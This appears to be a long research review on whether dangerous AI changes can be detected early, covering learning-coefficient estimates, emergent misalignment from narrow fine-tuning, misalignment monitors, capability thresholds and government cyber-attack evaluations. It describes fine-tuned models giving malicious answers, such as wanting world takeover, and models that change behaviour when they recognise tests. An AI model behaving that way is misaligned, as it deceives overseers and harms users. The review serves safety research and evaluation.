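Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed the coefficient through the training of two small networks. They cite Thom's catastrophe theory as part of their motivation, and the mathematics has a firmer basis here than it had in Gartree prison, because a network in training does have something like a potential, the loss, which anyone can measure. They used plateaus in the coefficient to divide training into stages, then looked for what else had changed in each. For a language model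 with 3 million parameters, they found the following:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow each token |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts using their positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model starts learning from its context |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

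The other network, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, it kept improving on typical prompts but got worse on prompts with unusually large numbers, and the coefficient fell. This is a modest example of what the programme is meant to detect, a decline in unusual conditions that ordinary test results don't show.

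The coefficient didn't provide advance warning of these changes. Hoogland and colleagues say that the stages "roughly coincided" with the changes, and they located the stage boundaries afterwards by smoothing the coefficient's curve. They found that the attention heads that would later form the induction circuit had begun to work together before the model's outputs changed. But they found this by measuring the connections between those heads, which they had chosen because they already knew about induction heads.

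One possible exception is that the language model's coefficient fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, just before the stage in which induction heads formed. In hindsight, someone could have treated the fall as a warning, much as Howe later used the previous-token head. But nobody has worked out how often such a fall would be a false alarm. There was also no theoretical reason to watch for a fall, because a Bayesian learner that gains accuracy with more examples normally moves to a higher λ. Hoogland and colleagues consider a full explanation of the falls an open problem.

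One of the programme's researchers has said that in toy models the coefficient reveals an ongoing transition earlier than test performance does, but that he didn't know whether this would be early enough to catch a new structure as it starts to form. He also guessed that the information needed to understand the structure is present at the transition itself. On that view, the aim is to detect transitions promptly, which is less ambitious than forecasting them but would still be useful to a developer who can pause a training run.

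### Estimates for models with billions of parameters

Urdshals and colleagues estimated the coefficient for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared it with how far they could compress each model, for example by storing its parameters less precisely, before the loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher coefficients were harder to compress, and the relationship was close to linear for much of training. The researchers offer this comparison as an independent check on the estimates, since nobody knows the true λ of such large models. It is decent evidence that the estimates track complexity, but it doesn't show whether they change when a model gains a new ability.

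Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, report that researchers have since applied the coefficient and related methods to a reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) with 9 billion parameters. Their own study of Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters, raises doubts about the standard estimates. The usual settings moved the parameters by about three times their typical size or more, far enough to change the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the trained network's immediate surroundings. In at least 21 of 24 test cases the estimate was negative, which is impossible for a true λ. The main reason is that the downhill moves trained the model further on the test examples, so its loss fell instead of rising. A pull 7,000 times as strong kept the parameters close, but then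 the loss hardly influenced the result.

These findings may be compatible with the compression results. Compression also changes a model's parameters by noticeable amounts, so an estimate based on large parameter changes could predict how well a model performs after compression. Ji and colleagues tested the estimator on a single artificial task, and it might work better with other data or settings.

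The task was to close nested brackets in the right order. Ji and colleagues first identified 26 components of the model that take part in the task, using experiments such as switching components off. They then measured the loss around all 144 components while keeping the parameters close enough to preserve the model's predictions. When the total curvature of the loss around a component changed between two checkpoints, the model's reliance on that component tended to change too, with a typical correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation reflected a trend shared by the whole model. A similar comparison at the end of training gave a correlation of 0.64 on the artificial task but only 0.16 on natural text containing brackets.

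The less local estimate gave a more discouraging result for anyone hoping to build an alarm. Over the whole of training, it correlated with how well the model represented the distance to the last unclosed bracket (0.46 after adjusting for general trends). But changes in the two from one checkpoint to the next were almost uncorrelated (0.02). A measure like this can show that a representation developed during training, but not when it developed.

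### Too many transitions to tell apart

Even a perfect estimate of λ might not single out a dangerous change in a large model. Suppose a run of 100,000 steps contains 1,000 small transitions, each of which takes 1,000 steps and raises λ by 5. About ten are under way at any moment, and λ climbs smoothly by about 50 every thousand steps. In one of the ten, the model might be learning to deceive its developers, but that transition would not stand out on the curve.

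A reader raised a similar worry, that a detector would go off constantly. One of the programme's researchers answered that transitions probably come in a range of sizes. He said researchers would find the largest first, such as the start of in-context learning, because these change how the whole network computes, and that the smallest would be too hard to detect to flood researchers with alarms. He conceded that the approach could fail if every transition that matters for alignment is small.

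That concession seems important because a harmful change need not be large. A model that already understands people well might need only a slight adjustment to start misleading them. Hoogland and colleagues likewise expect only "macroscopic" changes to show up as separate stages, and expect changes to be more gradual in larger models.

The programme's main answer is to estimate the coefficient for a single attention head or on a particular kind of text. A transition hidden in the overall estimate might then be obvious. But someone has to choose the text, so the method would require some of the same prior knowledge as Hennick and Corlouer's signal.

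### If the harm develops gradually

The reader who questioned the founders' reasoning pointed out that the new circuit in grokking seems to grow gradually. The founders replied that a circuit can grow steadily without its effect on the network's computation growing steadily. They are right, as the delayed jump in grokking shows, but some effects are gradual too. Pythia-1B learned to match brackets slowly, and by the end of training it still chose the right closing bracket only 59.5 per cent of the time. A harmful behaviour could develop in the same way.

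The method depends less on sudden change than the founders' rationale does. Researchers can estimate the coefficient at any checkpoint and compare it with earlier estimates, whether or not there was a jump in between. The small regression network became fragile over 280,000 steps, and the coefficient registered the change. If the estimates become reliable for large models, they could be as useful for slow changes as for abrupt ones, and the case for the programme would then depend little on the claim that most of the risk is sudden.

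A change in the coefficient doesn't show what changed in the model. A fall from 500 to 450 would look the same whether the model had become more honest or less. The founders hoped that measures of complexity would eventually help to distinguish a deceptive model from an honest one that behaves identically in tests. *Patterning* (2026), a more recent paper from the programme, states that a Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lower λ when two solutions have the same loss. If their λ differs by 1, a million examples make the simpler one about a million times as probable. But the theory doesn't imply that the honest solution is always the simpler one, so the learner may prefer a deceptive one.

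## Emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

A short course of fine-tuning can also change a model's values for the worse. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it malicious in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026. "Emergent" here means that the bad behaviour is broad and that nobody trained the model to show it. Wei and colleagues used the word differently, for abilities that appear only in larger models. Neither sense implies that the change is quick, but other researchers soon argued that emergent misalignment does develop quickly and that it is a phase transition.

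### From insecure code to unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, such as saying that it wanted to take over the world. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) puts the rate of harmful answers at 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and at 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how far the harm spread.

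*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that emergent misalignment did not appear in controls where the training code was secure, or where it was insecure but the data presented it as educational. Exposure to flawed code is therefore not enough to cause the effect. It seems to matter that the assistant gives insecure code to someone who didn't ask for it.

OpenAI researchers soon reproduced the result and extended it to other subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other fields. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Fine-tuning on the matching sets of correct answers did not cause broad misalignment.

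### A learned direction that turns

The claim of a phase transition comes from *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the effect with about the smallest change to a model that would work. They left the model's own parameters alone and trained an adapter, a small addition to one layer. In its simplest form (rank 1), the adapter consists of two lists of numbers, A and B, and changes the layer's output for an input x by

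α B (A·x).

A determines which inputs the adapter responds to, B is the direction in which it shifts the output, and α is a fixed multiplier of 256.

Turner and colleagues tracked how this direction changed during training and found that the adapter learned its harmful direction within a narrow window of training steps. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes the measurement as the cosine of the angle between two arrows drawn from the vector's current position at each step, one to where it was five steps earlier and the other to where it will be five steps later. A vector moving in a straight line gives −1, a right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1, so a peak marks a sharp turn.

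They reported a matching change in behaviour. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) describes it as a transition in "misalignment scaling behaviour", meaning how the model behaves when one multiplies the learned change. Multiplying the learned change can make a gradual shift look abrupt. In the invented example below, the vector grows steadily but turns towards a harmful direction between steps 150 and 200. The share of harmful answers is 40 per cent times the vector's length in that direction, capped at 40 per cent.

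| Step | Length of the vector | Fraction in the harmful direction | Harmful answers, as trained | Harmful answers, change multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.6% | 3% |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 7% | 36% |
| 300 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 11% | 40% |
| 600 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 24% | 40% |

The amplified model goes from nearly harmless to almost as harmful as it can get within 50 steps. Without amplification, most of the worsening happens after that. Amplification is a good way to find out when the model learned the direction, but it exaggerates how suddenly a user would have noticed a change.

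The direction is a better candidate for an order parameter than a test score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, recommends choosing a statistic other than the one being explained, and the direction meets that standard. The book also requires the change to sharpen as the system grows. Turner and colleagues found the turn in several model families and sizes, which suggests that it is common but does not show that it sharpens as models grow.

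Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce the turn. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned, and the vector turned sharply at about step 200. But the turn didn't coincide with the change in the model's answers, and in the later phases the vector swung back and forth whether the model was getting better or worse. This is good evidence against using the turn as a general warning sign. It is weaker evidence against the original finding, because they compared the turn in the one-vector run with answers from a run that used a much larger adapter.

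### Measuring the whole change in outputs

*Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (Arnold and Lörch, 2025) starts from a model's answers. Its method builds on *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024), which treats a model's possible outputs as a probability distribution and looks for where that distribution changes quickly. In one test, the prompt stated that some number T was larger than 42. For two chat models, the outputs changed most around T = 42, as expected if the models understand numerical order. The Pythia models instead showed a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because their tokenizer represents numbers up to 2020 with one token and larger ones with two. The method can find a change without being told what to look for, but researchers still have to work out what the change means.

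Arnold and Lörch used the training step as the variable for fine-tuning. They compared answers from different steps and found where the answers changed fastest. They then broke the change down using order parameters written in plain English, such as how aligned or how wordy an answer is, and had a language model judge the answers on each.

A simplified example shows how to calculate alignment's share of the change caused by fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning changes the style of every answer so much that a reader could always tell old answers from new ones. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the total change is 1. If 3 per cent of the answers also become harmful and none were before, comparing the answers only by whether they are harmful gives a change of 0.03, so alignment accounts for 3 per cent of the total.

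Schreiber and Goldstein report that Arnold and Lörch found roughly that share, and that alignment deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A small share can still be a serious harm, since a model that encourages violence in 3 per cent of conversations would be unusable. But because the share is small, a sharp overall transition in the outputs may be mostly a change in style.

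The behavioural change also came well after the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training examples are pushing the parameters at a given step. Truong calls the peak an early-warning signal because it came first, but a high gradient norm shows only that the model has a lot to learn from the data. In Rao and colleagues' experiment, the norm spiked both when they switched from risky advice to sound advice and when they switched back. Hennick and Corlouer's signal also rose before the change in this setting, but neither signal has a known false-alarm rate.

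### Gradual, late or early

In the largest replication, the timing of misalignment varied with the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, and compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. They tested the models with 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed that sentence with "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun before killing them.

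GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models did so with both random seeds. Three more did so with one seed, and seven never did. Results from reckless medical advice were very different:

| | Insecure code | Reckless medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| How often misalignment appeared | 28% of runs | All 12 models |
| Average progress when it appeared | 93% | 39% |
| Cases avoidable by stopping early, with at least 90% of the task learned | 71% | None |

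Most models fine-tuned on code had nearly mastered the task before their behaviour changed, so a developer could stop training in time. In models fine-tuned on medical advice, harmful behaviour emerged as they learned the task. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest this is because medical recklessness is much closer to the harms their test measures.

The way misalignment was measured may partly explain its late onset with code. A checkpoint counted as safe if the insecure model was not significantly worse than the secure one. A small decline could pass that test, so misalignment may have started earlier and grown more gradually than the table suggests. The timing also varied with the random seed. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

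*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence of a graded change. In most of its experiments, misalignment rose logarithmically as the training loss fell, so each halving of the loss added about the same amount. Varying the learning rate during training did little to change this pattern. Misalignment could still rise steeply over a few training steps, because the loss sometimes falls quickly. But it seems to depend mostly on how much of the bad data a model has absorbed, with no obvious point at which it switches on.

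Scoring can also make a change look more sudden than it is. Rao and colleagues, following Turner, counted an answer as misaligned only if a judge gave it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and more than 50 for coherence. If a model's typical alignment score fell from 60 to 35, that count would barely change, but a further fall to 25 would raise it sharply. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found a similar illusion in a different task, where models had to learn to prefer one word over a near-synonym, such as "shame" over "guilt". Their order parameter jumped even when they froze the word representations whose geometry was supposed to be changing. They concluded that the jumps came from the final step of the calculation, which converts a model's internal scores into probabilities.

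### How much depends on the data and the method

The effect is real but easy to weaken. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Changing the format in either direction reduced the rate of misalignment, by 52.5 per cent on average. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model became less broadly misaligned as the adapter's rank rose from 1 to 64, although it became more likely to write insecure code. Turner and colleagues' one-vector adapter may therefore be unusually likely to produce broad misalignment.

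Recovery from emergent misalignment also depends on the data. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred good examples could realign a model. In Rao and colleagues' first experiments, 40 were enough, and the model then resisted further bad training. But the good answers in those experiments were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, further bad training could misalign the model again.

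It is also unclear whether misaligned models share one internal cause. Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported in a companion paper that models trained on different bad advice developed very similar misaligned directions. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, finding a cosine similarity of 0.77 between the two directions in the Olmo model. But they found a similarity of −0.04 between the directions for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

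Wang and colleagues favour an explanation based on personas. They found a feature in GPT-4o associated with toxic characters. Strengthening this feature increased misalignment, and suppressing it reduced misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open models and traced them to stories about villains in the training text. Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona, because fine-tuned models behave worst on prompts that resemble their training data, while models told to be evil show no such pattern. The two accounts may be compatible if fine-tuning strengthens a villain-related feature most on prompts similar to the training data.

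### Could anyone have seen it coming?

Li and colleagues offer the best evidence that the pattern was predictable. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the training data in the model's internal representation. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to prompts closer to the centre, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This correlation is somewhat inflated because they averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer of each model, though the pattern held in many layers. Using a different method, Zhang and colleagues predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation between questions from the model's state before fine-tuning.

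These are forecasts of which prompts will be worst affected. They don't show beforehand that any prompt will be affected, because researchers learned what closeness implies from models that had already become misaligned. In 2024, someone could have calculated the same distances for the insecure code but would have had no reason to see them as a sign of danger.

Once researchers knew about emergent misalignment, they could build a useful monitor for it. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked how far four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters drifted along seven internal directions, including honesty and power-seeking. They calibrated the monitor on four datasets and tested it on three others. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged the problem no later than the first checkpoint at which more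 than 6 per cent of answers were misaligned. Across all the test checkpoints, it missed about four of the 217 dangerous ones and wrongly flagged about five of the 251 safe ones, a much better record than the gradient peak's. But the calibration needed examples of emergent misalignment, and a new kind of model or a different training method may require new examples.

Tests on smaller models could have either revealed the problem or falsely reassured developers, depending on the dataset. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, so a developer who tried that dataset on small models first would probably have seen nothing. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice affected every model they tested, down to 4 billion parameters. A developer who had fine-tuned a small model on such advice and then asked it about something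 else could have discovered the effect with little compute, however fast or slowly it developed. Li and colleagues say Betley's group found it by accident.

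## Dangerous-capability thresholds: the policy claim and the measured record

Policy-makers who worry about surprises such as emergent misalignment usually want developers to test models more and sooner. Companies such as OpenAI have set capability thresholds, which are levels of skill in fields like hacking at which the company must add safeguards or hold a model back. People choose where to set these thresholds, so a model can cross one without changing abruptly.

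### The unexpected capabilities problem

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early policy version of the no-warning argument in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They wrote that dangerous capabilities can arise "unpredictably and undetected", during development or after release, and called this the unexpected capabilities problem. They therefore thought it prudent for regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models could be dangerous enough to need regulating.

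Their first reason was that specific abilities can improve suddenly while overall performance improves smoothly. Their examples, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, came from the literature on emergent abilities, where all-or-nothing scoring may explain many of the jumps. They discussed the dispute over these jumps in an appendix.

Their other reasons for testing models before and after release would hold even if every ability improved along a smooth curve. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every possible task, and users find new ways to get more out of a model after its release, for example by asking it to reason step by step, connecting it to a search engine or fine-tuning it.

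One of their proposals was that developers avoid large jumps in capability between generations of models. A developer could replace one tenfold increase in computation with two increases of about 3.2 times. This works better if abilities improve smoothly, because each new model is then a smaller advance on the last. If an ability appears all at once at some scale, smaller increases help to locate the jump but do not make it smaller.

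### Rules that need only uncertainty

More recent policy statements rely less on sharp transitions. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, states that new capabilities are "often difficult to predict, even for developers" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*). It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Both statements could be true of an ability that grows slowly and steadily, if nobody knows how fast it is growing or how to measure it.

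In the press release, which appears in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, Bengio speaks of "significant leaps in model capabilities" over the past year. A fast, steady trend would also produce a large difference between consecutive annual reports, although the phrase sounds more like a claim about sudden change.

OpenAI's policy is an example of a rule based on uncertainty. A model reaches the company's "Critical" level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" this level for its upcoming model Astra, and it took precautions before it had a definite answer. By September, OpenAI was also listing an alignment evaluation that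 can block a model from internal use. Many such frameworks are voluntary, although the European Commission's powers to enforce the EU's AI Act were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

A rule like this can work whether capabilities improve suddenly or gradually, but it needs a stated standard of proof, because even a long run of failures doesn't show that a model will never succeed. Without such a standard, a company could trigger the rule for nearly every model, or for none, by changing how much it tests.

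### Steady trends and a changing pace

Broad measures of AI capability have risen fairly steadily since 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index has gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's internal version of the index has gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. A 14-point gain is equivalent to using about 8.6 times as much training computation, based on Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how the index responds to computation. However, a broad index can hide a jump in a single ability, just as a smooth loss curve can.

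*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined METR's time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon grew exponentially until the best models could do nearly everything in METR's collection of tasks. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. By early March, she thought this much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours or so (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). The 95 per cent confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the collection had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

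In November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, Cotra's central forecast from January was too low by less than one doubling. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks, but it suggests that growth was roughly exponential, as forecast, and faster than expected.

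In the same update, models did much worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A developer can't extrapolate from a score of zero, so the steady trend on checkable tasks gives little indication of when models might gain this ability.

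Progress in real work also looks less dramatic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that take four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He is right that the gap is large, since agents that still fail more than half of such tasks are far from reliably doing a week's work. Whether it is growing is harder to judge, because employees may have given the agents harder tasks as the models improved.

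Figures for released models can also lag behind companies' in-house capabilities. In November, METR reported on progress at Anthropic, including its unreleased models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at released models could see one step up, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise the same pace as before.

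The clearest break from an earlier trend is in hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models, measures the length of hacking tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

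AISI had checked that its February estimate did not depend on any single model, and leaving one out moved the doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate was therefore a stable summary of past models, but it didn't predict the performance of the next two. It is unclear how far they exceeded it, because Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. AISI said in May that it could not yet tell whether these results were a one-off or a new, faster trend.

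### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI also tests models on whole attacks. In one test, "The Last Ones", a model must take control of a simulated company network, which requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that the full attack would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

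"No model had ever finished, and then one did" sounds like the crossing of a threshold. But long tasks produce this pattern without one. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and that one failure ends the attack. It then finishes with probability p³², and the average number of steps it completes is

p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p).

| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
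|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.7 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 15.3 | 19% |
| 0.98 | 23.3 | 52% |
| 0.99 | 27.2 | 72% |

Under the formula, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95.3 per cent per step, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 implies 97.6 per cent, or about half as many errors per step. Their chances of finishing would then be about 21 and 46 per cent respectively. With those chances, Opus 4.6 would fail ten times in a row about 9 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview would succeed three times or fewer in ten about a quarter of the time. The results are therefore compatible with a steady improvement, although both models finished less often than the formula predicts.

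The formula is only an approximation, mainly because some steps are much harder than others. If 31 steps each have a 99 per cent chance of success and one has a 30 per cent chance, the model finishes 22 per cent of the time. Raising the chance on that step to 90 per cent triples the completion rate to 66 per cent. A few hard steps would explain why the models finished less often than their averages suggest. In AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", Mythos Preview got stuck in the sections on ordinary office computing, so the test did not show what it could do with industrial equipment.

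Success at one step can also affect the next. Suppose half of all attempts start well and then have a 99 per cent chance at every step, while the other half start badly and have a 90 per cent chance. The model would finish 38 per cent of attempts, compared with 16 per cent if every step independently had the average 94.5 per cent chance. Models can also retry failed steps. AISI found that models got further when allowed more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million per attempt, so the success rate per step depends partly on the token budget.

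Other evidence suggests that long chains of steps magnify modest differences between models. METR observed in 2025 that AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. On AISI's short "apprentice" tasks, Mythos Preview scored about the same as several rivals, according to UC Today. A developer who tracked only the share of completed attacks would have seen zero until Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.6 had already completed half the steps on average, which gave some warning that a complete attack might be near.

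### The network that was supposed to last

A much steeper change came in December 2026. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

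The test was easier than AISI intended. A configuration error gave the models more network access at the start, and no security staff were there to respond. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026)). But AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)), and better supporting software or a larger budget might have improved them.

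Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a true success rate of at least 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If Sol also had twelve attempts, its rate could have been as high as 22 per cent. For a task with 32 independent steps, those rates correspond to success rates of 99.2 and 95.4 per cent per step. The error rate per step would have to fall about sixfold, which is a large improvement for one generation but doesn't require a new kind of ability.

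The security company Irregular compared the same two generations in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On single network-attack tasks, Astra's average success rate was 100 per cent and Sol's was 94 per cent. On finding and exploiting flaws, Astra averaged 100 per cent and Sol 85 per cent. The two were practically equal at avoiding detection. Irregular called the increase in overall cyber capability sharp, although these differences on single tasks were modest.

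But AISI also saw the Astra models do original security research to get past obstacles, which it had not seen in its earlier simulations. The Astra models may have acquired a skill that Sol lacked, like the bottleneck skill in some versions of the sharp left turn. An all-or-nothing score can't distinguish between these explanations. AISI could learn more by giving partial credit and by testing models with abilities between Sol's and Astra's.

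The missed prediction is evidence that dangerous capabilities can surprise experts, but it is weaker evidence that earlier measurements give no warning. Hacking results had already exceeded AISI's trend in the spring, and in August OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

### Surprises without a threshold in scale

Some surprising results come from a change in the test, not in the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments that measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. At GPT-6 Astra's launch, OpenAI announced a score of 99.9 per cent. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the same model scored 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. The higher score came from a harness with specialized supporting software. A graph that plotted one model's score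 on the standard harness and the next model's on the specialized one could show a 37-point jump with no change in ability.

Both scores can matter for safety. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, but someone who wants to misuse a model will use the best software available. A dangerous-capability test therefore needs the stronger set-up, or an allowance for what it would add. AISI similarly limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its short hacking tasks so that it can compare them over time, but says this understates what they can do.

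Evaluators may also miss a difference between versions of one model. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version did so in 6 of 10, though chance alone could account for that difference. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A company that tests only the first version of a model would not know whether later training had made it more dangerous.

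Different tests of the same model can lead to different conclusions about a threshold. In September, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In December, the same model took control of AISI's hardened network with the help of a configuration error. The model would have fallen below a threshold of "can attack a hardened network" in the first test and met it in the second.

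Users can discover abilities that no laboratory test covers. Anderljung and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that some of a model's abilities come to light only after a million people have used it. Some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to the International AI Safety Report's press release. Such a model might pass every test at every size and then surprise its developers after release, even if its abilities had grown gradually.

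### How often to test, and how early to act

If an ability grows smoothly but fast, developers can choose a testing schedule with a short calculation. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at some time horizon, that the horizon doubles every T months, that the developer tests every I months, and that safeguards take R months to put in place. To be ready in time, the developer has to act when the measured horizon reaches a fraction

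2^(−(I + R)/T)

of the dangerous level. With tests every three months and another three months to install safeguards, this gives:

| Doubling time | Act at this fraction of the dangerous level |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 59% |
| 4.7 months | 41% |
| 3.6 months | 31% |
| 2 months | 13% |

A developer who relied on AISI's November 2025 estimate would have planned to act at 59 per cent. By February the right figure was 41 per cent, and results from the next models suggested that even this might be too high. Developers would be sensible to assume a faster pace than the latest estimate.

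Measurement error can matter even more than the pace. For Opus 4.6, the top of METR's confidence interval was 5.5 times the central estimate. If a developer wants to be safe even if the true horizon is at the top of that interval, the fraction for a 3.6-month doubling time falls from 31 to about 6 per cent. Testing every month instead of every three would raise the fraction by a factor of about 1.5. A better set of long tasks that lowered the top of the interval to twice the estimate would raise it by a factor of 2.75.

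A sharp jump at a predictable scale calls for a different schedule. Suppose a forecast from small models puts the jump at 10²⁶ operations of training computation, but could be wrong by a factor of 2.5 in either direction. The developer should have safeguards ready by 4 × 10²⁵ operations, then test often until 2.5 × 10²⁶. Testing after every 20 per cent increase in computation would cover this range in about ten tests. In this case, the margin depends on how precisely the developer can locate the jump, and the size of the jump determines only how strong the safeguards need to be.

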